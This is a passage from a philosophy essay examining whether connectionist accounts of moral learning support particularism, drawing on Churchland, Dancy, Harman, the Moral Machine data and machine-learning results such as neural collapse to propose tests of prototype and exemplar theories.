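Guarini and Dancy therefore differ over the length of the list of exceptions. Guarini calls a list surveyable if people can use it as a premise when deciding what to do. He allows the *amount* that a feature counts to vary without limit. Planning, for example, might make a killing worse if robbers plan how to shoot bank clerks who offer no resistance, but less bad if soldiers in a just war plan how to keep within the laws of war. Killing still counts against the act in both cases, so "Killing counts against an act" remains a usable principle however many such influences there are. But the list of conditions under which killing doesn't count against an act, or counts in its favor, has to be short.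 Otherwise there might be a true principle that nobody could use. Guarini also has to assume that the features which count for or against acts don't cancel one another, because if they did, his test for which way each one counts would fail.

Dancy identifies default reasons by asking what needs explaining. If killing counts against an act, nothing needs explaining, but if it doesn't, something does. Guarini objects that the first case may need explaining too, since people who think it permissible to kill the man blocking the cave may be surprised to hear that the killing still counts against the act. This shows that people can be unsure which way a feature counts, but it doesn't weaken Dancy's test much. He can reply that the test concerns what calls for an explanation, not what surprises people.

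### Formulas too long to survey

A defender of Dancy can grant that a network has learned a pattern, and that its weights and activation functions amount to a formula for that pattern. They can reply that the formula is too long for any moral thinker to state or follow, so it can hardly be a principle that the thinker's moral thinking depends on.

The reply has some force. Every trained network can be described by some formula, even one trained on the verdicts of a gang that thinks betrayal is the only crime. If generalism claimed only that such formulas exist, it would be true of any learner with fixed responses, no matter how bad its judgments were.

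The length of a network's formula doesn't show that the moral pattern it has learned is complicated. A network with thousands of weights might learn to classify acts as impermissible exactly when they involve revenge, and one short sentence would then describe all its verdicts. The formula's length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest rule that fits the verdicts. A defense of particularism on these grounds has to show that no much shorter rule fits nearly as well.

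The formula for Nadia's jokes makes this more precise. If each of the fourteen features always counts by a fixed amount, the rule needs 14 numbers. Allowing every pair of features to interact, as mimicry and the sister do, adds 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 more. Allowing every possible combination brings the total to 2¹⁴ = 16,384, including one constant. Particularism about rules that describe people's judgments is plausible if those rules need a large share of these numbers, and implausible if a few dozen are enough. Berker's *Particular Reasons* describes particularists as rejecting the search for basic principles however many we allow, even 207.

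### Twelve million choices about a driverless car

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked for a short rule of this kind in judgments from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide who should die in dilemmas involving driverless cars. Players in more than 200 countries had made about 40 million choices. The researchers used 12,478,340 of them, all from dilemmas in which an empty car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained each model on 80% of these choices and tested it on the other 20%.

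Their simple models give a value to each kind of character in the game, such as a man, a girl or a dog, and add up the values on each side. The larger the difference between the totals, the more likely a player is predicted to save the more valuable side. If the left side is worth 1 more than the right, the models predict that *e* ÷ (*e* + 1) ≈ 73% of players will save it, where *e* is about 2.718.

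| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| One value for people and one for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each of 20 kinds of character | 73.2% |
| The same, with two moral principles added | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |
| The model with two principles, plus six further features | 77.1% |

The fourth model's two principles count against a side if the car has to swerve to save it, and against pedestrians who are crossing illegally. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and received the same information about each dilemma, but had to learn how to combine it. It outperformed the simple models only when trained on more than about 100,000 choices. Experiments with a few hundred participants may therefore be too small to reveal complicated patterns in moral judgment.

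The researchers then looked for dilemmas in which the network did much better than the simple two-principle model. In one, the car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, and it could swerve and hit a cat that was crossing legally. In this dilemma, 77.9% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%. The simple model predicted only 41.1%, because it counted both her illegal crossing and the need to swerve against saving her. In another dilemma, the choice was between a man and a boy, and 11.3% of people saved the man. The network predicted 9.7% and the simple model 41.7%.

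The researchers concluded from such cases that players noticed what kind of choice they were facing, such as people against animals or old against young. When they added six features, one for each type of contrast, the simple model predicted 77.1% of the choices, which closed almost three-quarters of the gap between it and the network. The remaining gap of 0.3 percentage points is about 7,500 of the 2.5 million test choices.

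By a simple count, the improved model needs 20 values for characters, 2 for principles and 6 for types of contrast, 28 in total. If the network had a single output unit, it had 42 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 3,424 weights, not counting bias terms. So a rule less than a hundredth as long fitted these choices almost as well. The reply that the network's formula is too long to survey therefore fails, or nearly fails, for this set of judgments. Few people could do the arithmetic with 28 numbers while deciding whom to save, but they could read the numbers on one page and see which way each one counts.

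The result is narrower than it may seem. Each dilemma contained only a few kinds of fact, and the players never learned, for example, that the woman had promised to keep off the road or that someone had pushed her onto it. Dancy's examples depend on unexpected facts of this sort. The six added features were also the categories that the game's designers had used to construct the dilemmas. Although the players didn't know about these categories, the design gave a short model a better chance of success than it would have with judgments about everyday life.

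The simple model describes the combined choices of many people. If 77 out of 100 players save one side in a dilemma, a model given only the dilemma can correctly predict at most 77 of their choices. This explains why even the network was wrong so often. Averaging may also have hidden complicated differences between individuals. A study of particularism about individual judgment would need hundreds of verdicts from each person.

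Some of the remaining errors look like exceptions to exceptions. Players strongly preferred people to animals, but this preference was much weaker when all the people were criminals. A penalty for swerving mattered much more in some types of contrast than in others. Agrawal and colleagues proposed adding these features next. A particularist will predict that the additions never end, whereas a generalist will predict that each one helps less than the last and that they soon stop being worthwhile. So far, the Moral Machine data fit the generalist's prediction better.

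The model also can't show how moral reasons behave, because people can be wrong about them. Some of the game's dilemmas contrasted fat characters with fit ones, or high-status characters with low-status ones. A rule that includes these features may predict what players do, but that wouldn't make someone's weight a reason to let her die.

### From old cases straight to a new one

Even if judgment without principles is possible, it may not be justified. McKeever and Ridge defend a generalist account of practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) finds their arguments unconvincing and suggests that, once we separate the different things that need explaining, a particularist can explain how someone knows that a particular act is right.

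Gilbert Harman found support for a related claim in the mathematics of machine learning. In *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005), he asked whether someone can be justified in accepting a moral judgment that isn't based on any general principle, even one she accepts but can't put into words. In inductive learning, a learner uses known cases to find a general rule and then applies it to new ones. In transduction, she goes directly from the known cases to the particular new cases she has to judge, without first deciding what to say about every possible case. Harman reports that research on statistical learning has shown that transduction can be more effective than induction, and concludes that it can be reasonable, including in moral matters.

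Suppose Nadia rates how warm a speaker's tone is from 0 to 10. She knows that one joke, at 2, was cruel and another, at 10, was friendly. From this alone, an inductive learner might put the border halfway, at 6, so a joke at 7 would be friendly. Now suppose she has to judge five new jokes, at 3, 4, 5.5, 7 and 9.5. She has no verdicts on them, but the widest gap is between 7 and 9.5. If jokes of the same kind tend to cluster, the border probably falls in that gap, and the joke at 7 is cruel. She doesn't need to decide exactly where in the gap the border falls, because none of the jokes she has to judge is there.

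A network can show at most that a system is able to judge without stored principles, whereas Harman gives a reason to think that such judgments can be justified. But his argument relies on transduction, which doesn't fit the networks that Churchland and Guarini describe, because training fixes a network's response to every possible input before any new case arrives. This is induction, with the general rule stored as weights. Comparing new cases with remembered ones is closer to what Harman has in mind, so his argument suits exemplar accounts better than prototype accounts.

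Transduction is also awkward as a method of moral judgment, because the verdict on one joke depends on which other jokes Nadia judges with it. If the new jokes were at 2.5, 7, 8 and 9, the widest gap would lie between 2.5 and 7, and the joke at 7 would count as friendly. Whether the manager was cruel surely doesn't depend on what else is on Nadia's list. She can reply that the list gives her evidence about where cruelty ends, just as more fossils may help a biologist see where one species ends and another begins. That is a good reply if the jokes are a fair sample, but not if somebody chose them to move the border.

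Harman thinks it is a difficult empirical question whether people reason like this. He later suggested a somewhat different picture in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011), where he says that internal reasoning tends to be unconscious and that there is evidence it works by parallel constraint satisfaction. In this process, many considerations affect one another at once until they settle into a stable pattern.

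In an experiment, everyone could learn the same two verdicts, and then one group could judge the first list of jokes and another group the second. If people use transduction, more of those with the first list should call the joke at 7 cruel. Ordinary contrast would have the opposite effect, since a joke at 7 seems warmer after several cold ones. If people instead apply a rule they formed from the two verdicts, both groups should judge the joke the same way.

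## Can the theory say when moral learning has gone wrong?

Suppose a boy named Leo joined a gang when he was eleven. At fifteen he can tell at a glance which strangers will hand over a phone without a fight, and he is disgusted by anyone who talks to the police. He judges new cases quickly and consistently, and the older members agree with him. He seems to have acquired the sort of trained perception that Churchland describes.

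The toy network that learned to tell cruel jokes from friendly ones can also learn from Leo's gang. The gang considers mocking a stranger harmless fun, so the output should be 0. They consider mocking a fellow member, who is close to the teller, an outrage, so the output should be 1. With the same starting weights and training procedure, the weights now approach 0 and 1, whereas with Nadia's verdicts they approached 1 and −1. The error approaches zero in both cases because it measures only the difference between the network's answers and those someone supplied.

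This is a version of the is-ought problem. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. An account of how Leo's prototypes formed describes only what is. Even if we knew every connection in Leo's brain and in Nadia's, we would still have to ask which of them is right about robbing strangers.

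### "Twisted" prototypes

Churchland discussed people like Leo in 1998. In his view, children who grow up without examples of decent behaviour may be good learners, but the prototypes they acquire are "thoroughly twisted". He thinks the damage is hard to repair because a young adult learns less readily than a child, has missed the company of tolerant friends and wise elders, and may have to unlearn his habits in a prison full of people with similar ones. Churchland suggests that governments might do more good by spending public money on poor children's surroundings. He also speculates that a drug might one day temporarily restore a child's capacity for learning, so that young offenders could have a better moral education.

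The same drug would make it easier to train a kind young man to rob people, so anyone who used it would need to know which prototypes were twisted. Churchland's first reason for calling them twisted is that skills like Leo's work, crudely, where he learned them but fail in the "more coherent" society outside. This can't be a general standard, because a gentle boy would be a misfit in Leo's gang and someone who hides refugees is a misfit in a police state. Ward (2005), in *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, quotes Mark Johnson's similar observation that breaking a promise to an officer of a dictatorship is very different from lying to one's spouse about an affair.

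Churchland defines moral pathology as the absence or corruption of normal moral skills. In the brain, this amounts to failing to form a "suitable" set of prototypes or to activate them normally. He says words such as "suitable" and "normally" get their meaning partly from neurobiology and partly from the moral understanding found in common sense and the law.

Neurobiology helps a lot in judging that something went wrong with EVR, the accountant whose life fell apart after brain surgery. Doctors could compare him with the man he had been, and a scan showed the injury. Leo's brain may be healthy, and Churchland thinks that most moral failures come from a poor upbringing alone. In Leo's case, "twisted" therefore rests on common sense and the law. Churchland is entitled to use them, since his theory was never meant to replace them. He ended his 2015 essay by denying that he wanted to deduce any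 moral rule from how the brain works. But he still has to explain why we should trust common sense and the law more than the gang.

### The parallel with science

Churchland's explanation, which he repeated in his debate with Clark, is that societies learn about morals much as scientists learn about nature. The child in the banana story learned that she had misread the scene when her expectations failed, and he thinks something similar happens to whole societies over centuries. A society teaches its children certain prototypes, forces them on adults who offend, and lives with the results. Legislatures, civil servants and courts record those results and adjust the rules.

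One objection is that planets move as they do whatever astronomers believe, whereas people make their own societies. Churchland replies that science and morality each deal with something fixed and something people can change. Engineers can't alter the laws of nature but can build many things with them, and legislators can't alter basic human nature but can arrange many kinds of institution around it. This is partly right. A law that made parents give up their babies would meet resistance almost anywhere, so some arrangements fail even if people think well of them. But human nature also includes loyalty to a small group and pleasure in dominating others, so a gang can fit human nature too.

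Owen Flanagan, whose views are otherwise close to Churchland's, doubted in "The Moral Network" (1996) that moral consciousness makes much genuine progress. He thought it wanders without direction as economic and social conditions change. Churchland answered that he could find no difference between the brain mechanisms behind moral and scientific thought, and no significant difference between the institutions that manage them. He concluded that moral progress must be as possible and as likely as scientific progress. He added that it has actually happened, since the Vatican no longer threatens people with torture.

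The argument from shared mechanisms is weak, because the same mechanisms also produce learning that makes no progress. Churchland himself mentions that the astronomer Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes for rich clients. Kepler used the same brain for astrology and astronomy, and both fields had long traditions and trained practitioners. Astronomy made progress because its predictions of where planets would appear were precise enough to turn out wrong, and astronomers changed their theories when they did. The parallel between moral and scientific learning holds only if moral prototypes can fail in some comparable way.

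Churchland does better when he replies to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that the virtues had flourished in the close communities before the Enlightenment and had declined since. Churchland says that people could have mourned the old science in the same way, since astrology, alchemy and the medicine of the four humours also belonged to a close-knit way of life. He thinks the Enlightenment's main achievement was a lasting tolerance of different communities, together with institutions that compare their practices, criticise some and copy others. He values this process more than any particular moral theory that came out of it.

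This lets him criticize the gang without assuming that its verdicts are wrong. The gang beats members who question it and has no dealings with outsiders from which it might learn, and we would distrust a laboratory run that way. However, a different gang could let every member speak, vote on its rules, study the methods of other gangs, and still rob strangers.

### Explaining values and justifying them

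The philosopher Virginia Held objected in 1996 that in ethics "we seek recommendations rather than explanations", and that it is a mistake to reduce human experience to what science can explain. In *Mind and Morals*, a review of the book that contains her chapter, Yee (1996) quotes her claim that cognitive science has "rather little to offer ethics" and is not persuaded by her defence of it. Churchland partly agrees with Held, because he leaves recommendations to moral and political thinkers, but he thinks they will do better if they know how people learn. His advice about young offenders is an example. If we want Leo to stop robbing people, it matters a good deal whether a lecture can change him or only years of practice can.

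Ward follows Flanagan in giving any scientific approach to ethics two tasks. The first is to explain how people come to have their values, and the second is to show why some values are better than others. Churchland's account of prototypes belongs to the first. Churchland himself asked whether a child who learns moral distinctions is learning "genuine Moral Truths" or undergoing "mere socialization", and he answered that she is learning how best to organise her own and other people's affairs. Whether that answer completes the second task depends on what "best" means.

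Ward draws on the American pragmatists, especially John Dewey, to argue that a single kind of inquiry can deal with both facts and values. He thinks the gap between the two opened because philosophers judged beliefs about the world by their truth and decisions by their success. Churchland rejects truth as the standard for beliefs. He holds that the brain represents things by patterns of activity rather than sentences, so its representations are good if they help a person act well in her surroundings. Ward concludes that beliefs and decisions should both be judged by their success. On this view, we can know that some ways of living are better than others just as, in Dewey's comparison, we know that some methods of surgery or farming are better.

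But surgeons mostly agree about what an operation is for, while Leo and the people he robs disagree about what an evening in the park is for. Ward also describes success as a set of connection weights that tends to "minimize the error messages", but Leo's error messages come from the gang. Paul and Patricia Churchland's 1996 reply to Flanagan has the same weakness. They said that we must always measure a person's virtues against the lasting features of the local social economy, and for Leo that economy is the gang.

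Ward gives reasons for thinking that success is more than local approval. Organisms that take more than their surroundings can supply ruin those surroundings, and he expects badly run societies to suffer in a similar way. His example is Los Angeles between 1940 and 1960, where air pollution set off a struggle among businesses, private organisations and several levels of government and changed how they dealt with one another. He also argues that the many groups in a society have different outlooks and keep their values under review by criticising one another, and that a group that won't engage with the others eventually fails.

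Smog harms the factory owner as well as everyone else, which helps explain why the city acted. But many wrongs harm only people who can't retaliate. A gang that robs a few strangers a week can keep going for decades, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. Ward sets no date for "eventually", so it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against the claim.

### A standard from biology

Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, goes further than Churchland. He accepts the connectionist account of moral skill and adds a standard based on the biological idea of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Casebeer uses a "modern-history" theory of function, which looks at what has preserved a trait in the recent past. Feathers, for example, may first have spread because they kept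 animals warm, but in most birds today they persist largely because they enable flight. On his account, moral claims are about what people need in order to function properly, and good moral judgment is the skill of meeting those needs.

He thinks some facts about function settle a moral question, others only narrow the options, and in a few decisions we are free to choose because the options don't affect function at all. He concludes that people should form deep friendships rather than wide ones, relieve the suffering of others, tell the truth, run their societies as liberal democracies, and tolerate some variety in ways of life.

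Held's charge fits this project much better than it fits Churchland's, because Casebeer holds that moral conclusions can follow deductively from non-moral premises, if we construe the premises properly. He therefore has to answer G. E. Moore's open-question argument. Moore pointed out that someone can agree that an act has a certain natural property, such as producing pleasure, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. He inferred that goodness can't be identical to any natural property. Casebeer replies that Moore relies on a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued does not exist. The reply has some force, because a person in 1700 who knew what "water" meant could still have asked whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, had anyone suggested it, and yet it is. So goodness might turn out to be proper function, but Casebeer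 needs evidence that it is, just as chemists had evidence that water was H₂O.

The gang is a good test of whether his list follows from function alone. Its members have deep friendships, tell each other the truth and look after one another when they are hurt. The gang falls short of the list in how it treats the suffering of outsiders, but it is far from clear that our recent evolution favoured kindness to outsiders. If men who raided their neighbours' stores left more children, then raiding also had an evolutionary function.

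Casebeer distinguishes immediate functions from more distant ones, which suggests a reply. Raiding mattered only as a way to feed a family, and people can now do that better by trading. But the most distant function is leaving descendants, and some tyrants have left a great many. Someone has to decide which functions count, and it is hard to see how to do so without a moral view. Casebeer recognizes the danger and lists morally repugnant implications and a lack of genuine authority among the objections he has to meet.

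### What failed when people turned against slavery?

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to free enslaved people in most of its colonies. A century earlier, few Britons had objected to slavery. If moral learning resembles science, something during that century should have served as a failed prediction.

Churchland's account of moral argument fits the campaign against the slave trade well. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion showing a kneeling man in chains and the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" It encouraged people to assimilate the man to a prototype they already had. This explains how people changed their minds, but a medallion could have encouraged a change for the worse in the same way.

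Defenders of slavery did make predictions that failed. Many said that enslaved people were content, yet enslaved people ran away and rebelled. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, explained the escapes by inventing a disease, "drapetomania", that supposedly made people flee. Scientists sometimes protect a failing theory with an extra assumption like this, so the parallel with science is close here. But the failed claim was a factual one, about contentment. A planter who knew that the people he enslaved were miserable, and cared only about sugar, had made no false prediction.

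The planters had warned that emancipation would damage the sugar colonies, and Jamaica's sugar output did fall sharply afterwards. Judged by sugar output, abolition would count as a failed experiment.

The misery itself is a better candidate. The autobiography that Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published in 1789 was something like new data for British readers who knew little about plantations. But owners and overseers had seen the misery every day, and enslaved people had known of it from the beginning. So part of what changed was whose experience legislators took into account.

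Churchland could say that slave societies were doing bad science. A legislature that ignores enslaved people learns less about how human beings can live together, just as an astronomer who threw away every observation made by a poor person would learn less about the planets. This is probably his best answer, but it assumes that the legislature wants to know how everyone can live together. Rival astronomers share the goal of predicting where a planet will be, whereas the planters wanted to know how to produce sugar and had the observations they needed for that.

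Saying that they should have wanted to know more amounts to saying that everyone's experience counts. Most people would accept this moral claim without much argument, but a theory of how prototypes form does not supply it. The claim is enough to justify calling Leo's prototypes twisted, because for four years the other members corrected his mistakes while the people he robbed never had the chance to.

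## What does the theory predict about networks trained on moral examples?

Leo and Nadia learned opposite verdicts about mocking strangers. If Churchland is right, they should still extend what they learned in the same way, by assimilating each new case to the nearest prototype. So the theory predicts how a learner will treat new cases, whoever supplied the verdicts in training. Researchers can easily test this on a network by training it on a hundred chosen examples, recording its verdicts, then resetting it and training it again on ninety. They can't do this with Leo because they can't wipe his memory.

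A prediction of the theory is worth testing only if a learner who applied a general rule would behave differently. Each prediction therefore needs a competing prediction for the rule-following learner and an observation that would distinguish the two.

### Confidence and distance

A network might learn from many sales of cars and houses that hiding a fault from a buyer is wrong. To test whether it applies a rule or judges cases by their likeness to familiar ones, we could plot its confidence across fifty increasingly strange cases that all clearly involve hiding a fault from a buyer, such as a man who sells a beehive without mentioning that the queen is dead. Steady confidence would favour the rule, and confidence that fell as the cases became less familiar would favour likeness.

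Some networks assign a higher probability to a classification as a case moves away from the prototype. In the earlier example, the output unit that separated lies for gain from tactful kindnesses computed the total 0.6 × deception − 0.8 × protection + 0.04. A common formula for converting a total *t* into a probability is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). A lie with scores of 0.8 for deception and 0.1 for protection has a total of 0.44, which gives a 61% probability that it is a lie for gain. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the total to 4.04 and the probability to 98%, although the case's distance from the "lie for gain" prototype at (0.9, 0.1) grows from 0.1 to more than 7. The total depends on how far a case is from the border between the two categories, and a case far from that border can also be far from every familiar case.

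Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU units pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a network of such units as confident as we like. Radial basis function networks, by contrast, respond to how close a new case is to each stored training case. Far from all of them, the responses fade and the network gives every category about the same probability. Such a network implements an exemplar account, and its confidence falls with distance, as the theory of likeness requires.

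The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to scores between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images either, because pixel brightness is also bounded.

### Capture by the nearest category

Churchland thinks people strongly tend to assimilate their circumstances to the nearest prototype they have. A network that did the same would judge an unfamiliar case as it judges the nearest category. Suppose an impressionist leaves a widow a voicemail in her late husband's voice, as a surprise for her wedding anniversary. If the network's nearest category for this is "tactful kindness", we should expect it to approve. A learner with the rule "Don't deceive people who haven't agreed to it" would check whether the widow knew who was speaking.

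A third possibility has more experimental support than the other two. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. If 70% of the training cases were wrong acts, the network would tend to drift towards "70% likely to be wrong" on unfamiliar cases, whatever they resemble.

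They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on unfamiliar material, such as sketches after training on photographs. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a separate simple model could tell the new material from the old. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs moved to the constant. The researchers think this happened because unfamiliar inputs produced less activity in the later layers, so the outputs depended mostly on constants built into those layers. They also found exceptions, including inputs altered to fool the network.

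The voicemail case can separate all three accounts if wrong acts make up most of the training set. We describe increasingly strange versions of the case, keeping each one nearest to the "tactful kindness" prototype and stating each time that the widow didn't know. On Churchland's account the network should keep approving, and on the rule account it should condemn every version. If Kang and colleagues are right, it should approve at first and end up giving about a 70% probability that the act is wrong.

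The constant answer also depends on how the trainer scores mistakes. In some of the experiments, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. Guessing beats declining on average only if the network is more than 80% likely to be right, so the best constant answer is to decline. A moral classifier trained this way might therefore give no verdict on the voicemail. Churchland allows for something similar when he says that a trained network treats inputs that fit none of its categories as noise.

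### Lopsided examples

Churchland says that a narrow or skewed set of examples will give a network categories that misrepresent the social world. If all the lies for gain in the training set are blatant swindles at (1, 0), the border with "tactful kindness" moves. A lie as deceptive as Nadia's answer to Tom (0.8) used to need a protection score above 0.65 to count as a kindness, and now it needs only 0.57. The network is more lenient about subtle lies because its examples of lies for gain were all crude. Someone who had learned the rule "Don't lie for gain" from the same swindles would apply it as strictly to subtle lies as to blatant ones.

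Irrelevant details can also skew the training examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed an experiment to detect this. A moral version might train a network to distinguish lies told for gain from kindnesses. Half of the lies in the training set take place over the phone, while the other lies and all the kindnesses take place in person. The network then has to judge a kindness done over the phone. A learner that follows a rule ignores the phone, because the difference between lying and kindness already explains every verdict in the training set.

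Suppose the first axis is 0 for a lie and 1 for a kindness, and the second is 0 for in person and 1 for over the phone. The average lie is at (0, 0.5) and the average kindness at (1, 0). The new case, a kindness over the phone at (1, 1), is 1.12 from the average lie and 1 from the average kindness, so a prototype learner classifies it correctly by a margin of 0.12. An exemplar learner compares it with the nearest remembered cases, a lie over the phone at (0, 1) and a kindness in person at (1, 0). Both are 1 away, so it can only guess. If no training case had involved a phone, both learners would have been right by a margin of 0.41.

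Dasgupta and colleagues ran the experiment on film reviews, with sentiment in place of lying and the word "film" in place of the phone. When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When half the training reviews of one sentiment contained it, the network correctly classified only 30% of the reviews that had the opposite sentiment and contained the word. They found the same effect in pictures of celebrities. One network recognised blond men as men 75% of the time when its training set contained no blond women, and 60% of the time when it did. This improvement with less information would be hard to explain if the network had learned a rule.

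The film review results fit both prototype and exemplar learning, because the network learned "film" more easily than sentiment, and a prototype learner also makes the mistake in the phone example if the second axis counts for more than 4/3 as much as the first. But with the faces, part of the gap remained after controlling for how easily the networks learned each feature. This slightly favours exemplars over a single average for each category.

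### Retraining and its side effects

Suppose a trainer thinks the network is too lenient towards doctors who hide bad diagnoses from their patients. The network's examples of lies for gain are centred on (0.9, 0.1). She adds an equal number of protective lies by doctors, centred on (0.9, 0.5), with the same label, which moves the average of the whole category to (0.9, 0.3). Nadia's comforting falsehood, at (0.8, 0.7), was 0.61 from the old prototype and is √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.3 − 0.7)²) = √0.17 ≈ 0.41 from the new one. It is now closer to that prototype than to "tactful kindness", which is still 0.54 away.

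The verdict on Nadia changes from kindness to wrongful lie, although she isn't a doctor and nobody trained the network on her case.

A changed verdict on Nadia wouldn't by itself show that the network judges by likeness. A learner that drew the rule "Doctors must not deceive their patients" from the new examples would not change its verdict on her, but one that drew the rule "Don't deceive people to protect them" would condemn her too. The trainer needs cases equally close to the new examples, some covered by the rule being tested and some not. If the network judges by likeness, its verdicts on both groups should change at about the same rate.

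Prototype and exemplar accounts differ on how much retraining it takes to reverse the verdict on Nadia's answer. On the prototype account, if the original training set contains 100 lies for gain, the trainer has to add 22 protective lies to move the average far enough. On the simplest exemplar account, one is enough, because a remembered lie at (0.9, 0.5) is only 0.22 from Nadia's answer, closer than a typical kindness is.

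The accounts also make different predictions about lies that fall between the two groups. The new prototype, at (0.9, 0.3), is in this region, where there may be no examples. A lie at that point should be the clearest wrong of all if the network compares cases with an average, but less clear than a typical example from either group if it compares them with remembered cases. Some networks might form two prototypes within the category, and their results here would resemble those the exemplar account predicts.

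Retraining a real network changes its weights directly, without calculating averages, and the effects can spread further than these distances suggest. For example, the network without a hidden layer began to classify a murder for money as permissible after retraining.

### Examples against sentences

A comforting falsehood may be wrong if the person hearing it has asked for the truth. Churchland argues that stated rules don't make anyone a good pianist or chess player, so he should expect a network to learn this exception sooner from examples than from a sentence. Contrasting examples probably work best. Suppose a network has three inputs, for deception, protection and whether the person asked for the truth. All its weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. It is first trained on a falsehood at (0.8, 0.7, 1), where the correct output is 1, for wrong. The weights become 0.4, 0.35 and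 0.5. It is then trained on the same falsehood told to someone who didn't ask, at (0.8, 0.7, 0), where the correct output is 0. The first two weights fall to about 0.17 and 0.15, while the third stays at 0.5. The network now scores the two falsehoods at about 0.75 and 0.25. The corrections partly cancel for the features that the cases share, so most of the weight ends up on the feature that differs.

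If the network stores rules, the sentence "Comforting falsehoods are wrong if the person has asked for the truth" should immediately change its verdicts on every sort of falsehood. Clark argues in *Word and Action* that moral thought needs both linguistic tools and know-how built on examples, so he should expect the sentence to help most when the network also sees examples. An experimenter could give one copy of a network the pairs, another the sentence and a third both, then compare their verdicts on new falsehoods.

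A network like Guarini's takes in only codes for fixed phrases, so it can't receive the sentence. The experiment needs a network that processes ordinary language. The experimenter should also remove the sentence before asking for verdicts. Otherwise a good result might mean only that the network used the sentence as an external aid, the way a person adding up figures uses pencil marks in Churchland's comparison.

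### Neural collapse

A network can draw a border between two categories without representing the centre of either. Some classifiers nevertheless end up with something very like stored prototypes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using seven collections of pictures and three network designs. They gave every class the same number of pictures and kept training after the networks had practically stopped making mistakes on the training set. Four changes then took place in the last hidden layer and the weights leading out of it:

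- The patterns for each class gathered ever more tightly around the class average.
- The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, as far apart as possible.
- The weights leading to each class's output lined up with that class's average.
- The network's choices came to match the class with the nearest average.

Papyan and his colleagues call these four changes neural collapse. The last one makes the network classify as Churchland says a brain does, by finding the nearest prototype. The weights also align, so that each output unit's connections become a scaled copy of its own prototype.

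However, the equal angles count against his picture of moral space, in which similar vices lie close together. With *C* categories, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(*C* − 1). For the six vices in his drawing, that is −1/5, or an angle of about 102° for every pair. Lying would then be no closer to cheating than to murder. Differences in typicality would also disappear, because a small fib and a ruinous fraud would end up at the same point if both were examples of lying.

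Later work suggests this happens less completely outside the original experiments. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the patterns for training pictures often collapsed, but those for new pictures never did in their tests. This result helps Churchland in one way, because new cases can still be more or less typical. But it means that tightly packed training cases are weak evidence about how a network will treat new ones.

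Hui and colleagues also argued that collapse can destroy useful distinctions. Suppose a network learns only to separate wrong acts from kind ones, and its training set has equal numbers of lies, thefts, betrayals, frauds and assaults. If one of its layers maps every wrong act to the same point, a classifier trained only on that layer's output could identify the kind of wrong at most a fifth of the time. In their experiments, they first trained networks on two broad groups, such as odd and even digits, and then on the individual digits. The more tightly the patterns had gathered in the first stage, the worse the networks did in the second. Guarini's network also learned only two verdicts, but it had not collapsed completely, since its permissible cases still differed in recognisable ways.

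Collapse is also less complete in some large classifiers. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the patterns within a class kept a spread of about a third of the length of the class average on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that each class does gather around its average in a simplified three-layer network after long enough training.

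Moral examples are also unlikely to come in equal numbers. Most children hear far more fibs than blackmail threats. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that the angles between class averages then depend on class sizes, and that classes with too few examples can merge into a single point. A network trained on little blackmail and little bribery might therefore fail to tell them apart, an extreme form of the distortion that Churchland expects from skewed samples. But the result depends on how the trainer averages errors. With 90 fibs and 10 cases of blackmail, the usual average gives blackmail a tenth of the influence. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves that the symmetrical arrangement returns if training minimises an average that gives each class equal influence.

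Disagreement among labelers may prevent collapse. If one person labels a comforting falsehood "wrong" and another labels it "kind", a network can't match both labels, so it never reaches zero training error, the point at which Papyan and his colleagues began to look for collapse.

### Measuring the space first

None of these predictions can be tested until someone measures the learned space independently of the verdicts. If the trainer adds the doctors' lies and the network still excuses Nadia, a defender of the theory can say that her case must have been far from the new examples, and if the verdict changes, he can say that it must have been near. The scores for deception and protection were invented, so they can't show how close her case was.

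To make a real prediction, an experimenter would have to choose a layer and a measure of distance, calculate the distances between cases before retraining, and write down which verdicts she expects to change. Retraining may change those distances as well as move the prototypes, so she should retrain several copies of the network and check whether the original distances predict the changes in verdicts better than simpler measures do, such as how many words two descriptions share.

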